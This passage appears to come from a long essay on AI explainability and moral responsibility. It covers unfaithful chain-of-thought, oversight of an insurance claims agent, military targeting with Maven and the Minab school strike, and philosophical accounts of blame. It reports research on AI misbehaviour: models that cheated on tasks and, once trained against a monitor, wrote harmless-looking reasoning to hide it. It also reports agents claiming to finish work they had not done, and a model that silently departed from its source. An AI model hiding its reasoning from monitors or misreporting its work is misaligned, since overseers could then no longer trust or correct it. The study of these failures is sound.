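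She cannot use the agent's record of correct decisions to fill this gap. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between the faithfulness of a model's reasoning and the correctness of its answer. It did find that the less certain a model was of its final answer, the less faithful the step that produced the answer tended to be, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. So if she has time to investigate only a few claims, she should start with those where the agent was least certain of its decision.

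### Comparing a model's account with its computation

Researchers can also look for the real cause inside the model. This is difficult because a single artificial neuron usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a more readable network to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Its units, called features, often respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced which others and kept only the strongest links.

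The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and the researchers test it by changing that model's features. The model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers suppressed its features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to study how the model adds 36 and 59. One path through the graph estimated the size of the sum, since something near 36 plus something near 60 is roughly 92. Another worked out the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. Asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. People learn that method at school, but the graph showed a different one. They explain that the model learns to add through one process and to describe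 addition through another, by imitating explanations in its training data.

Reasoning written before an answer can mislead in the same way. In another test, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote that the cosine was 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine itself. A claims agent could likewise take its conclusion from the colleague's note and then search the plumber's report for support, and its explanation would mislead even though everything it wrote about the corrosion was true.

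A specialist using such methods may be unable to tell the manager what decided this claim. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The prompts were also short, whereas an agent handling a claim may read dozens of pages.

More recent tools have their own limits. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three that read a model's internal activity. Such tools had helped in earlier experiments to uncover behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into models, but this study looked at mistakes that arise naturally. For example, the model Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, apparently because the function's input names, "max" and "min", misled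 it. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers.

They gave a second AI system the transcript of such a mistake and asked it to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the three tools improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone. The tools' reports usually mentioned both the thing edited and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

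The edits revealed more than the tools did. A full investigation used 5 to 15 different edits and cost one or two dollars. For a disputed claim, the insurer could run the agent thirty times with the colleague's note and thirty times without it, then compare the decisions. If the agent nearly always refuses with the note and nearly always pays without it, the manager knows what decided the claim, even though nobody can say how the model works inside. But she can test only the causes she thinks of. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to automate the search for suspicious passages. Its method puts a model's internal activity into words at each token and trains a classifier to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful.

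### Whether incomplete reasoning is still evidence

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, in reply to Barez and colleagues, that reasoning can be incomplete without being unfaithful. A model that fails to mention a hint may still have described a real part of how it reached its answer. When models could write more, they mentioned hints up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings.

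A model's written reasoning may also be more trustworthy on hard tasks. If the model cannot reach an answer without writing down intermediate steps, the text is part of the computation. Barez and colleagues and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* both cite evidence for this. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) examines it by inserting errors into a model's reasoning and checking whether they affect what the model writes next. A claims agent that has to reconcile five conflicting documents may therefore reveal more in its reasoning than one that could decide immediately.

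Incomplete reasoning can also alert overseers to misconduct. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which AI agents' reasoning revealed that they were cheating on their tasks. In 2026, Anthropic reported that the written reasoning of its model Claude Opus 4.8 "is a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". Such reasoning helps an overseer predict what an agent will do, but it may omit some of what led the agent to act.

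Barez and colleagues accept these uses but object to treating the text alone as an explanation. A language model performs many computations in parallel, and a single line of argument can describe only some of them. If one route to an answer fails, the model may use another, so deleting a written step often doesn't change the answer. On some tasks, models do better when they write meaningless dots before answering. The extra tokens give them more computation, which suggests that some of the benefit of written reasoning does not depend on its content.

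Training can make the problem worse. When Baker and colleagues rewarded models for reasoning that passed a monitor's check, the models kept cheating but learned to write reasoning that looked harmless. An insurer could get the same result by training its agent until managers stop complaining about the agent's explanations.

Barez and colleagues also examined how much other researchers rely on such text. They had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7 per cent, the method or the safety argument depended on the text being faithful. Among the 35 medical papers, the share was 40 per cent.

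Barez and colleagues give three reasons to demand more of a machine's explanations than of a person's, even though people rationalise their decisions too. In important matters we can check people's accounts against documents and other evidence, people do not normally learn to separate their stated reasons from their real ones, and we may inspect a model's internal activity but not a person's thoughts. The first reason is weaker than the other two, because an insurer can check its agent by removing a remark from the input and rerunning the decision, thirty times in an afternoon if necessary, whereas it cannot make a claims handler forget a colleague's remark and decide the case again.

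Much like Herbert's feature scores, the agent's reasoning can show the manager that the colleague's note influenced the refusal, but it cannot rule that influence out. She can still take responsibility for the refusal by reading the file and deciding for herself whether the corrosion justifies it. If it does, the refusal may be correct even though the explanation was unfaithful. But another householder with the same corrosion and no note in the file may have been paid, and the manager will not discover that by checking this claim alone.

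### More steps than anyone can read

She can read the whole file only if she has few claims to review. Suppose the agent handles 300 claims a day and takes 40 steps on each. At ten seconds a step, reading all 12,000 would take more than 33 hours. So she has to rely on summaries, and if the agent writes them, they have the same weaknesses as other accounts written after the decision.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gives a reason to check summaries against the original material. It tested whether models stayed faithful to sources they had to work from, including some that conflicted with the models' safety training. In 65.1 per cent of the reasoning texts from a Claude model, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. The reasoning looked responsible, and a reader who had not seen the original instruction would not have known that the model had changed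 its task. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without mentioning it. A manager who read a summary of the plumber's report could be misled in either way, so she needs to check at least some claims against the report itself.

An agent's statements about what it did are easier to check than its statements about why. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing a task when the computer's records showed that they had not. A simple program can compare the agent's summary with the insurer's records to check whether the agent wrote to the plumber and which documents it opened. If the records show that the agent opened the colleague's note just before refusing, but the summary omits the note, the program can flag the claim for a rerun.

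Some harms do not appear in any single step. When the research group's agent declined a student's requests for supervision, each refusal had a good local reason. Baum and colleagues add a second example, in which the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen correspondents. Each recipient has a plausible claim to see it, but together the messages spread confidential work further than the head of the group would have allowed. She could find every explanation convincing and still miss the harm. A count of declined meetings by type of person, or a list of everyone who received the manuscript, would reveal it without any explanation from the agent.

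### An agenda set in advance

Supervising an agent step by step removes the benefit of having one, so Baum and colleagues argued in September 2026 that much of the oversight must happen beforehand. The principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts, writes a "normative agenda" that states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, which considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back. The claims manager might write that the agent should settle valid claims promptly, that it may not refuse more than £5,000 by itself, that a colleague's opinion is not evidence, and that it must refer any claim in which the documents conflict. Under these rules, the householder's claim would have gone to the manager before anyone refused it.

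After the agent has worked for a while, the manager compares what it did with the agenda, finds what she forgot to write down, and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues require that she can state the agenda as reasons, not just as commands, that she can read the agent's record and compare it with the agenda, and that her revisions change the agent's behaviour. A system that produced a million correct justifications would fail the second requirement if no human could read them.

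On this account, the manager is answerable for a wrongful refusal even if she did nothing wrong and could not have foreseen it. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person can answer for something only if she had the opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and nobody has that opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues, following Kiener, reply that the manager had an opportunity earlier. Her role required her to guard against wrongful refusals, and when she wrote the agenda she could take precautions against such refusals in general, even if she could not foresee this one. They call this strict answerability, by analogy with legal offences that require no intention or negligence.

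The argument by itself shows only that she is answerable, not that she is blameworthy. Baum and colleagues say that blame becomes possible again if she was negligent in writing, checking or revising the agenda. Suppose she had run the test with deleted notes, seen that colleagues' remarks often changed decisions, and still left them out of the agenda. She would then have believed that wrongful refusals were more likely under her agenda than under one with an extra rule, which would satisfy Beckers's knowledge condition even if she did not know that a note had decided this householder's claim. Since the rule would have taken only one sentence to add, it is hard to see what could excuse her.

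If the manager never ran the test, her blame depends on whether a competent manager would have. As the evidence about planted hints becomes better known, she will find it harder to say nobody could have expected her to check. Philosophers who think blame requires foresight of the specific harm will object that she is to blame for a careless agenda, not for this refusal. But the householder lost £9,000 to the kind of error the missing rule would have prevented, so the distinction seems to make little difference to how much blame she deserves.

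Suppose instead that she wrote the rule, tested it and reviewed the results every week, and the agent then failed in a way nobody had seen before. She owes the householder an answer but has a good excuse. The company that supplied the agent may also owe an answer if the agent failed to follow the agenda, though the company too may have taken every reasonable precaution. Baum and colleagues say that strict answerability closes the responsibility gap, but it closes only the accountability gap. If everyone was careful, the culpability gap remains, although it may not be unjust to blame nobody for an accident that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

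The manager's answer may also be incomplete. She can defend the agenda, but if the agent's stated reasoning was unfaithful, she may sincerely give the householder a false account of why it refused the claim. Baum and colleagues hold that the householder is still entitled to an answer even when nobody can reconstruct what the agent weighed. An unfaithful record can also mislead the manager in her weekly reviews, because it can appear to follow the agenda when the agent did not. She can rely less on the record by rerunning claims and comparing refusal rates, which doesn't require the agent to report its reasons correctly.

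Baum and colleagues accept that agendas and inspection records can end up satisfying regulators without changing what the agent does. They also hold that nobody should yet deploy a high-risk agent that cannot meet their requirements. This gives a second ground for blame, because a person who deploys an agent she knows she cannot inspect has already failed in her duty, however well she wrote the agenda.

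In an insurance company, that person may not be the claims manager. Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single human principal and leave institutions for later work. They also note that an employer's policies can restrict what the manager writes. If the company's executives have told her to reduce payouts and forbidden her to refer more claims to staff, she can't add the rules that would have protected the householder. The executives are then to blame for what the agenda lacks, even if they have never read any of the agent's reasoning.

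## Choosing targets in war, a decision with several parts

A claims manager who doubts an agent's refusal can check it by reading one file. An officer who approves an air strike has to answer several kinds of question: what the building is, whether the information about it is still true, how many civilians the strike would kill, and whether the military gain would justify their deaths. An explanation that helps with one of these questions may be useless for the others.

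Isaac Taylor, the Stockholm University philosopher who imagined Judge Joe, wrote about the general problem in *Is Explainable AI Responsible AI?* (online 2024, print 2025). He starts from the idea that responsibility gaps may arise because people do not know how an AI system will behave. If so, XAI might help to avoid them by giving people some understanding of the system, but Taylor finds significant limits to how far existing techniques can do this. He concludes that keeping people responsible may require different techniques in different circumstances, and possibly new ones that avoid all the problems he identifies.

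Choosing a target in war is a multi-faceted decision, meaning that its parts demand different kinds of knowledge, so several limits of explanation apply at once. Using different techniques in different circumstances is easy enough when a bank needs one and a hospital another, but it is harder when all the circumstances occur in one decision.

### The parts of a targeting decision

Suppose a system classifies a long, low building on the edge of a town as a rocket store and recommends bombing it. If it used a satellite image, a heat map could show that the system responded to the loading bays and not to a shadow. The officer reviewing the recommendation would still not know whether the lorries that stop there carry rockets or groceries.

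She may learn more from the system's past accuracy, provided she allows for how rare rocket stores are. Say the system scans 10,000 buildings, including 100 rocket stores, and correctly classifies 95 per cent of the stores and 95 per cent of the other buildings. It flags 95 stores and 495 other buildings, so only 16 per cent of the flagged buildings are rocket stores. She therefore has a strong reason to have someone watch the building before she approves a strike. By Robbins's reasoning, she would then not need the heat map, because the identification is a verifiable output.

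The system may instead have taken the identification from a database. Feature scores could then show that one entry contributed most to the recommendation. A counterfactual explanation could show that the system would not have recommended the strike if the entry had read "school". Both explanations would be faithful, but neither would reveal that the entry was outdated because the building had since become a school.

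The date of the entry would be more useful. If 3 per cent of such sites change their use each year, an entry is out of date in 3 per cent of cases after one year, and after ten years in

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26 per cent.

Displaying a date requires no explanation technique. The officer still won't know whether this building has changed, but she will know she needs a recent picture of it.

To predict civilian harm, planners must estimate how many civilians will be in or near the building and what share of them the weapon would kill. A transparent model could multiply the two. If eight civilians work at the rocket store by day and the weapon would kill half of them, the model predicts four deaths. The officer can see from the formula that a strike at night, when only two are there, would kill one. But the prediction depends on the building still being a rocket store. If it is now a school with 400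 people inside, the strike would kill 200. The officer could understand the calculation completely and still underestimate the deaths by a factor of fifty. Someone can check the prediction by counting the dead after the strike, but that is too late to prevent the deaths.

The last part is a value judgement. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage that the attackers anticipate. Nobody can verify this independently, even afterwards, so it resembles the choice of the best candidate for a job. Suppose a program gives the rocket store a military value of 10 and subtracts a fixed number of points, k, for each expected civilian death:

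score = 10 − k × deaths.

With four expected deaths, the score is 2 if k is 2, and −2 if k is 3. An officer can see from the formula how much weight it gives each death, much as a judge can see how many points a scale adds for youth, but she has to decide for herself whether that weight is defensible. A reason explanation would help her more, because she could learn from it what the value of 10 represents. Destroying the rockets might save a town from bombardment that night, or it might only add to the day's total of targets. She would then know what she was weighing against four deaths, but not which should count for more.

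The weighing also depends on the earlier parts of the decision. If the building is a school with no military use, there is no military advantage to weigh, and the law forbids attacking it however few people are inside.

### Combining the explanations

One could give the officer a separate explanation for each part. Suppose each explanation gives her a proper understanding of its part in 90 per cent of cases, and that the failures are independent. She then understands all four parts in

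0.9⁴ ≈ 66 per cent

of cases. Out of 1,000 targets, there would be about 344 for which she misunderstood at least one part. Many of those recommendations might still be correct, but she could not tell which. To understand everything in 90 per cent of cases, she would need a success rate of more than 97 per cent for each part.

In practice the failures would probably not be independent. She would fully understand 90 per cent of cases if the failures always affected the same targets, but only 60 per cent if they never did. An outdated database entry makes them more likely to coincide, because the identification, the harm estimate and the weighing may all rely on it. This raises the percentage, but her explanations would then all agree, and she might mistake them for several pieces of evidence when they all came from one entry.

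Explanations for the same image can also conflict, and *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes this as a common "disagreement problem" in medicine. If one heat map highlights the loading bays and another highlights the road, an officer has no easy way to tell which is faithful. A conflict between two parts of the decision may be more informative. If the system identified a rocket store by its heavy daytime traffic, but the harm estimate assumes that the road is empty by day, then the identification, the estimate or both are wrong, and the officer has a reason to investigate if she has time.

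Time is a problem even without conflicts, because one officer could hardly read four explanations for each of 1,000 targets in a day. A headquarters could have several officers share the reading, or give each part to a specialist, so that one analyst checks the images, another estimates the harm, and a commander sees only their conclusions. But splitting the work among specialists also splits the knowledge. Each person may act reasonably on what the others send her, while nobody knows enough to be to blame for the whole strike.

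Even an officer who understood each part perfectly might not see how they affect one another. Suppose that after a second look at the building, analysts are 95 per cent sure it is a rocket store, and the harm model predicts four deaths. Both figures may look acceptable. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that the building is a school where the strike would kill 200 people, the expected number of deaths is

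0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 200 = 13.8,

more than three times the figure on her screen. She would not find this number in an explanation of the identification or in an explanation of the harm model, because it comes from combining the two. She might also refuse to average the deaths in this way, and insist that a one-in-twenty chance of bombing a school is a reason to look again. How to treat that risk is a moral question about the decision as a whole, and explanations of its parts don't address it.

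### Maven and the strike on the school in Minab

The US military used AI on a large scale to help choose targets in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, a software platform for intelligence and command. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons.

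"Maven" can also refer to Project Maven, a broader Pentagon programme. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the platform from this programme, which began in 2017 and includes other tools, such as automated target recognition. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir has since been the main contractor. The distinction matters because a heat map might help explain the output of a tool that recognises vehicles in a picture, but it would be no use for explaining a recommendation that came from a database entry.

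A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds across the whole operation. That average doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because many teams can work at once and planners can prepare targets before a war starts. For example, fifty teams working around the clock could spend 72 minutes on each target. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review the intelligence, but he gave no figure.

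On the first day, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Some reports give totals above 170.

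The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian military compound. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that satellite images had for years shown the school walled off from the military area, with separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. US databases still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation said that some analysts had noticed the changes, but the main targeting database did not include them.

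Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). The sources said this contributed directly to the strike.

Much of this comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has not released its findings. KEYT reported in July that, according to members of Congress, the investigating officer had submitted a first version of the report in April and Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, had held it since. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted to limit Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until he released the investigation, according to Amnesty International USA. The findings were still secret on 26 November, when O'Connor's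 article appeared.

The role of AI is in dispute. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that investigators found reliance on AI-assisted targeting, outdated intelligence and outdated images had all contributed to the strike. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. In March, officials had told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that a common kind of human error was more likely, according to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Former military officials also blamed humans, saying Maven had received outdated data that people had compiled, Air Force Times reported.

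These accounts can be reconciled. If a program recommends a site because a database lists it as a military facility, the program may be working exactly as its makers intended. Palantir could be right that its software had no fault, and investigators could also be right that people relied on it too much. Palantir's UK head says that targeting decisions are up to the militaries that use the software, according to MyJoyOnline. Matthias applies the same rule to ordinary machines that behave as the manual describes. This defence would be weak if Palantir had known that its customers were likely to approve outdated targets and had done little to prevent it, but nothing in these reports shows that.

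Even less is known about the role of language models. The Oman Observer reports that Anthropic's model Claude does not create targets directly, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. The Pentagon has also used Elon Musk's Grok in Project Maven, according to a government legal brief described in Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a human made the final decision to strike the school. Even if he is right, we do not know what that person had seen or how long they had to look at it.

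### Who could have known

The failure described in these reports was in the second part of the decision, checking that the intelligence was current, and it probably affected the other parts. If planners estimated civilian harm for a Revolutionary Guard facility, they would not have expected a building full of children. An explanation of that estimate would have helped only if it led someone to question what the building was. None of the reports shows that the strike happened because people could not understand how Maven worked.

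Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians, believes nobody asked whether the site was still a military target or whether there were civilians in it. An analyst with a recent satellite image might have answered both questions without knowing anything about the software.

If the reports about the alerts are correct, the people who dismissed them had an important part of the knowledge that blame requires. To meet Beckers's knowledge condition, they needed only to believe that skipping the check made a wrongful strike more likely, not to know that the site was a school. Dismissing the alert would then be a benighting act, because it left people unaware of what they were about to bomb. Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible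 precautions, and rejected the idea of a blameless mistake.

The officials might still have a partial excuse. If the platform showed the same alert for almost every target, and almost every target turned out to be correct, they may have learned to treat the alert as routine. Neil Levy's argument would then count in their favour, but the possibility of killing civilians makes it hard to excuse anyone who had time to check. Judging their excuse would require knowing how many alerts there were, who could dismiss them, and how long a check took.

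Other people in the process may have known different things. The officer who approved the strike may have known about the dismissed alerts, or received a target that appeared to have passed every check. The analysts who noticed the playground may have tried to correct the database, or assumed that someone else would. The public cannot yet tell which of these people are to blame, but that does not mean there is a culpability gap.

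There is, however, a public accountability gap of the kind Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe. More than 120 days after the strike, the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Better explanations of Maven's outputs would not close this gap if the government kept those explanations secret too.

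### Whether soldiers need explanations

The International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense both consider explainability important for the responsible use of AI in war. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that they overestimate how much explanations can help the soldiers who use these systems.

Wood points out that many autonomous weapons contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radio signals from radar stations, and some missile defences select their targets mainly by speed and heading. Soldiers can use such weapons responsibly if they know when the weapons will and won't work. Other systems use AI so simple that people can understand it without special techniques. Still others use opaque AI, but only for choices that carry little moral risk. Wood thinks programs that fly fighter jets in close combat are an example, because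 they are unlikely to mistake a civilian for an enemy.

That leaves systems that are opaque and could make serious moral mistakes. Wood accepts that explanations help the engineers who design these systems or investigate why one has gone wrong. For the soldiers who use them, Wood considers human–machine teaming more important, meaning that people have worked with a system enough to predict its behaviour and respond to it. Wood compares this to working with animals in combat roles, where a handler can work well with a dog without being able to explain how it detects explosives. Wood also worries that commanders will treat explainability as a "check box" and take less care with a system because somebody has certified it as explainable.

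The experiments with doctors and house prices give some support to this worry, since explanations often failed to help people catch errors and sometimes made them worse at it. The argument from teaming is less convincing for a system like Maven. A handler can see when her dog is tired or distracted, but an officer's screen may look no different when the entry behind a recommended target is ten years old. She can learn from experience that old entries are unreliable, but to know that this one is old, she needs information about the individual case. A date and a recent image may be enough.

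Wood also assumes that militaries act in good faith and set their systems cautiously, so that they make fewer false identifications but miss more real targets. Such a setting could protect civilians more than an explanation would. In the 10,000-building example, a cautious setting might flag 60 of the 100 rocket stores and only 20 other buildings. An officer could then expect 75 per cent of the flagged buildings to be rocket stores, instead of 16 per cent. But Feldstein says that militaries currently use targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. If that is true, Wood's assumption may be wrong, and a soldier would need to know which setting her side had chosen before she could rely on her experience with the system.

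Mistaken targeting is much older than AI. In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies existing military practice could make the same errors faster. Lewis thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides, because without checks a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

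Lewis adds that militaries rarely ask for features that would protect civilians, and so don't get them. One such feature could hold back any target with an old database entry until an analyst attached a recent image. This would make someone look at the site, though it would not explain the system's recommendation. The feature could also record the name of anyone who overrode it, so that an officer who skipped the check to save time could not later claim she was never warned.

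## Assigning responsibility without an explanation

A rule can make an analyst responsible for looking at a target without telling her how the system works. For example, it can hold back every target with an old database entry until she attaches a recent image. Several philosophers think that responsibility for AI systems generally doesn't require explanations, but they disagree about what it should be based on instead. Some rely on a system's good record, some on the choices people made before the harm, and others on a promise to answer for the harm or on how people and machines share the work.

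### Trusting a good record

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They had good evidence that it relieved pain, and few people think they were wrong to rely on it. The philosopher Alex London defends opaque medical AI on similar grounds. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) summarises his argument that doctors often lack a theory of the diseases they treat, so preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one harms patients, who go undiagnosed or undergo needless tests. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems against the charge that preferring them may be a "lethal prejudice".

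Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a physician is justified in trusting an algorithm's result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this theory computational reliabilism. A good test score is not enough to establish that a process is reliable. Buijsman gives the example of a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well in a test, but it would not count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality.

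Much like Robbins, Durán and Jongsma also object that a program that explains an opaque system is itself opaque. But by their own standard, a physician could trust such a program without being able to follow it if tests showed that it was usually right. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians more accurate when they work with AI and help them justify their decisions.

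A system's record of accuracy does not settle who is responsible when it fails. Suppose a hospital uses a system that is right 97.5 per cent of the time to read 8,000 scans a year. It can expect about 200 wrong readings a year. A doctor who followed one of these had as good a reason to do so as a doctor who followed one of the 7,800 correct readings. Her reason for relying on the system also excuses her when it fails, and the excuse gets stronger as the system gets more accurate. We should therefore most expect to find nobody to blame when an excellent system makes a rare error.

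Defenders of reliability can accept this. If no available doctor or machine would have made fewer mistakes, the 200 patients were unlucky, like people who react badly to a well-tested drug. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) reply in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* that this argument assumes morality requires only meeting the accepted standard of care.

Durán and Jongsma do not go that far, because they hold that reliability is necessary but not sufficient to justify a physician's actions, and that she must still deliberate about the desirable course of action. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of their arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, and stress that being justified in believing a result is different from being justified in acting on it. If the physician has to deliberate, she can be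 to blame for doing it badly, for example by not asking how much a wrong reading would hurt this patient. She can ask that without an explanation, as the radiologist deciding on a biopsy could.

### Better decisions and fairer ones

Patients and applicants have to live with the final decision, and Buijsman points out that a more accurate system does not always improve it. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Participants were right 55.5 per cent of the time without AI and 53.9 per cent with advice from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time. The advice did not help because they usually kept their own answer when they disagreed with it. In Dell'Acqua's study of 181 professional recruiters, the mistake was relying on AI too much. Recruiters with a system that was 85 per cent accurate put in less effort, and did worse overall, than those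 whose system was 75 per cent accurate.

These results weaken London's argument, since a hospital that buys the most accurate system may not get the most accurate diagnoses. They do less to support XAI. Buijsman concedes that feature scores and counterfactuals have done little to improve people's reliance on AI. Buijsman's case for explanations rests partly on a few studies in which researchers designed explanations to make a particular task easier to check.

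Another objection is that people should be able to argue their case even if a system improves every outcome. A court, for instance, should hear a defendant even if hearing him would not change the verdict. Several philosophers whom Buijsman discusses make similar claims about automated decisions. Vredenburgh, for example, argues that people have a right to what they need to plead their own case, both before a decision and when they contest it afterwards. An applicant who learns only that the lender's system is 98 per cent accurate doesn't know what to argue against, even though she may well be among the 2 per cent it gets wrong.

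This objection is strong when the person affected can argue their case, as a defendant or a borrower can, but weaker when the task is reading a scan. A patient should have a say in her treatment, but her arguments have no bearing on whether the tumour is malignant.

Buijsman concludes that people must be able to explain the decision, but don't need to be able to explain the system. One health insurer automatically pays the claims that its system scores highly and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without AI. Under this arrangement, an employee who refused the claim for the ruined kitchen floor could have told the householder why. Researchers in Sweden tested breast screening in which a radiologist and an AI system read each image independently, and either could send the patient for more tests. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence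 explainability*, a review of the medical debate, reaches a similar conclusion to Buijsman's, finding compelling reasons against autonomous black boxes but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

Such arrangements reduce a decision's dependence on the system but don't always remove it. Buijsman also describes a system for suspected sepsis that suggests possible diagnoses and further tests but leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. The doctor can explain her diagnosis entirely by the test results. But if the system never suggests the test that would have revealed the infection, she may be unable to say why nobody ordered it.

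### Responsibility for accepting a risk

The hospital with 200 wrong readings a year knew roughly how many to expect. It could not know which patients it would harm, but it could have chosen a different system or paid for second readings. Himmelreich makes this argument about weapons, as Oimann and Tollon describe in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*. A commander may have no control over a particular harm that an autonomous weapon causes, but she controls the risk of it. Di Nucci, whom Lang and colleagues discuss, traces responsibility to whoever delegates the task. If clinicians let a program allocate scarce treatment by a weighted lottery, they are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a board.

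This answers Matthias's worry about control, and also his worry about prediction if foreseeing the general kind of harm is enough. But the hospital may still not be to blame. If its doctors would have made 400 errors on their own, it had a good reason to accept the 200. It is then responsible in Beckers's weak sense, and can justify its choice without needing an excuse.

Baum and colleagues' worry about hidden bias is harder to answer, because nobody knowingly accepts a risk that nobody could have foreseen. How often a bias is unforeseeable depends partly on how much testing a company does. Suppose a hiring system shortlists 40 per cent of Black women, who make up 3 per cent of applicants, and 50 per cent of everyone else. A trial with 2,000 applicants would include 60 Black women. Even if the system treated everyone alike, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time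 in eight, so an honest tester might dismiss it. In a trial with 20,000 applicants, including 600 Black women, chance would almost never produce such a difference.

A company that stopped its trial at 2,000 applicants could not say that the bias was undetectable, only that it had decided not to run the larger trial. Whether that decision was negligent depends on what the larger trial would have cost and how many people the system was going to assess. To find the bias, the company would also need to know the applicants' race and sex, which developers often don't. Baum and colleagues' objection stands if the company lacks that information, but a company that has it could find the bias without an explanation of any single recommendation.

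### Kiener's abundance of responsibility

The usual complaint about AI is that too few people are responsible for the harm it causes. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that there are too many. "Responsible" here means answerable, in the strict sense that Baum and colleagues later applied to AI agents. A person is answerable for a harm if two things hold, whether or not she was at fault:

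- **Causation:** she caused the harm or contributed to it.
- **Obligation:** she had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

Kiener starts with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver would be callous if he treated the death as nothing to do with him. Kiener explains this with the philosopher John Gardner's idea that when someone fails to act on a reason, it remains as a reason to do the next best thing. For example, a parent who fails to take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow. The driver can no longer keep this child safe, so the next best thing includes answering to the parents, even if he can say only that he did his best and failed.

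Kiener does not regard this as conclusive proof, and the callousness could have another explanation. Perhaps the driver owes the parents sympathy and a truthful account because he was so closely involved in their loss, not because he is responsible for it. But a passer-by who saw the accident would also owe them sympathy and the truth. Kiener's account explains why the parents could demand that the driver justify his conduct but could not demand this of the passer-by.

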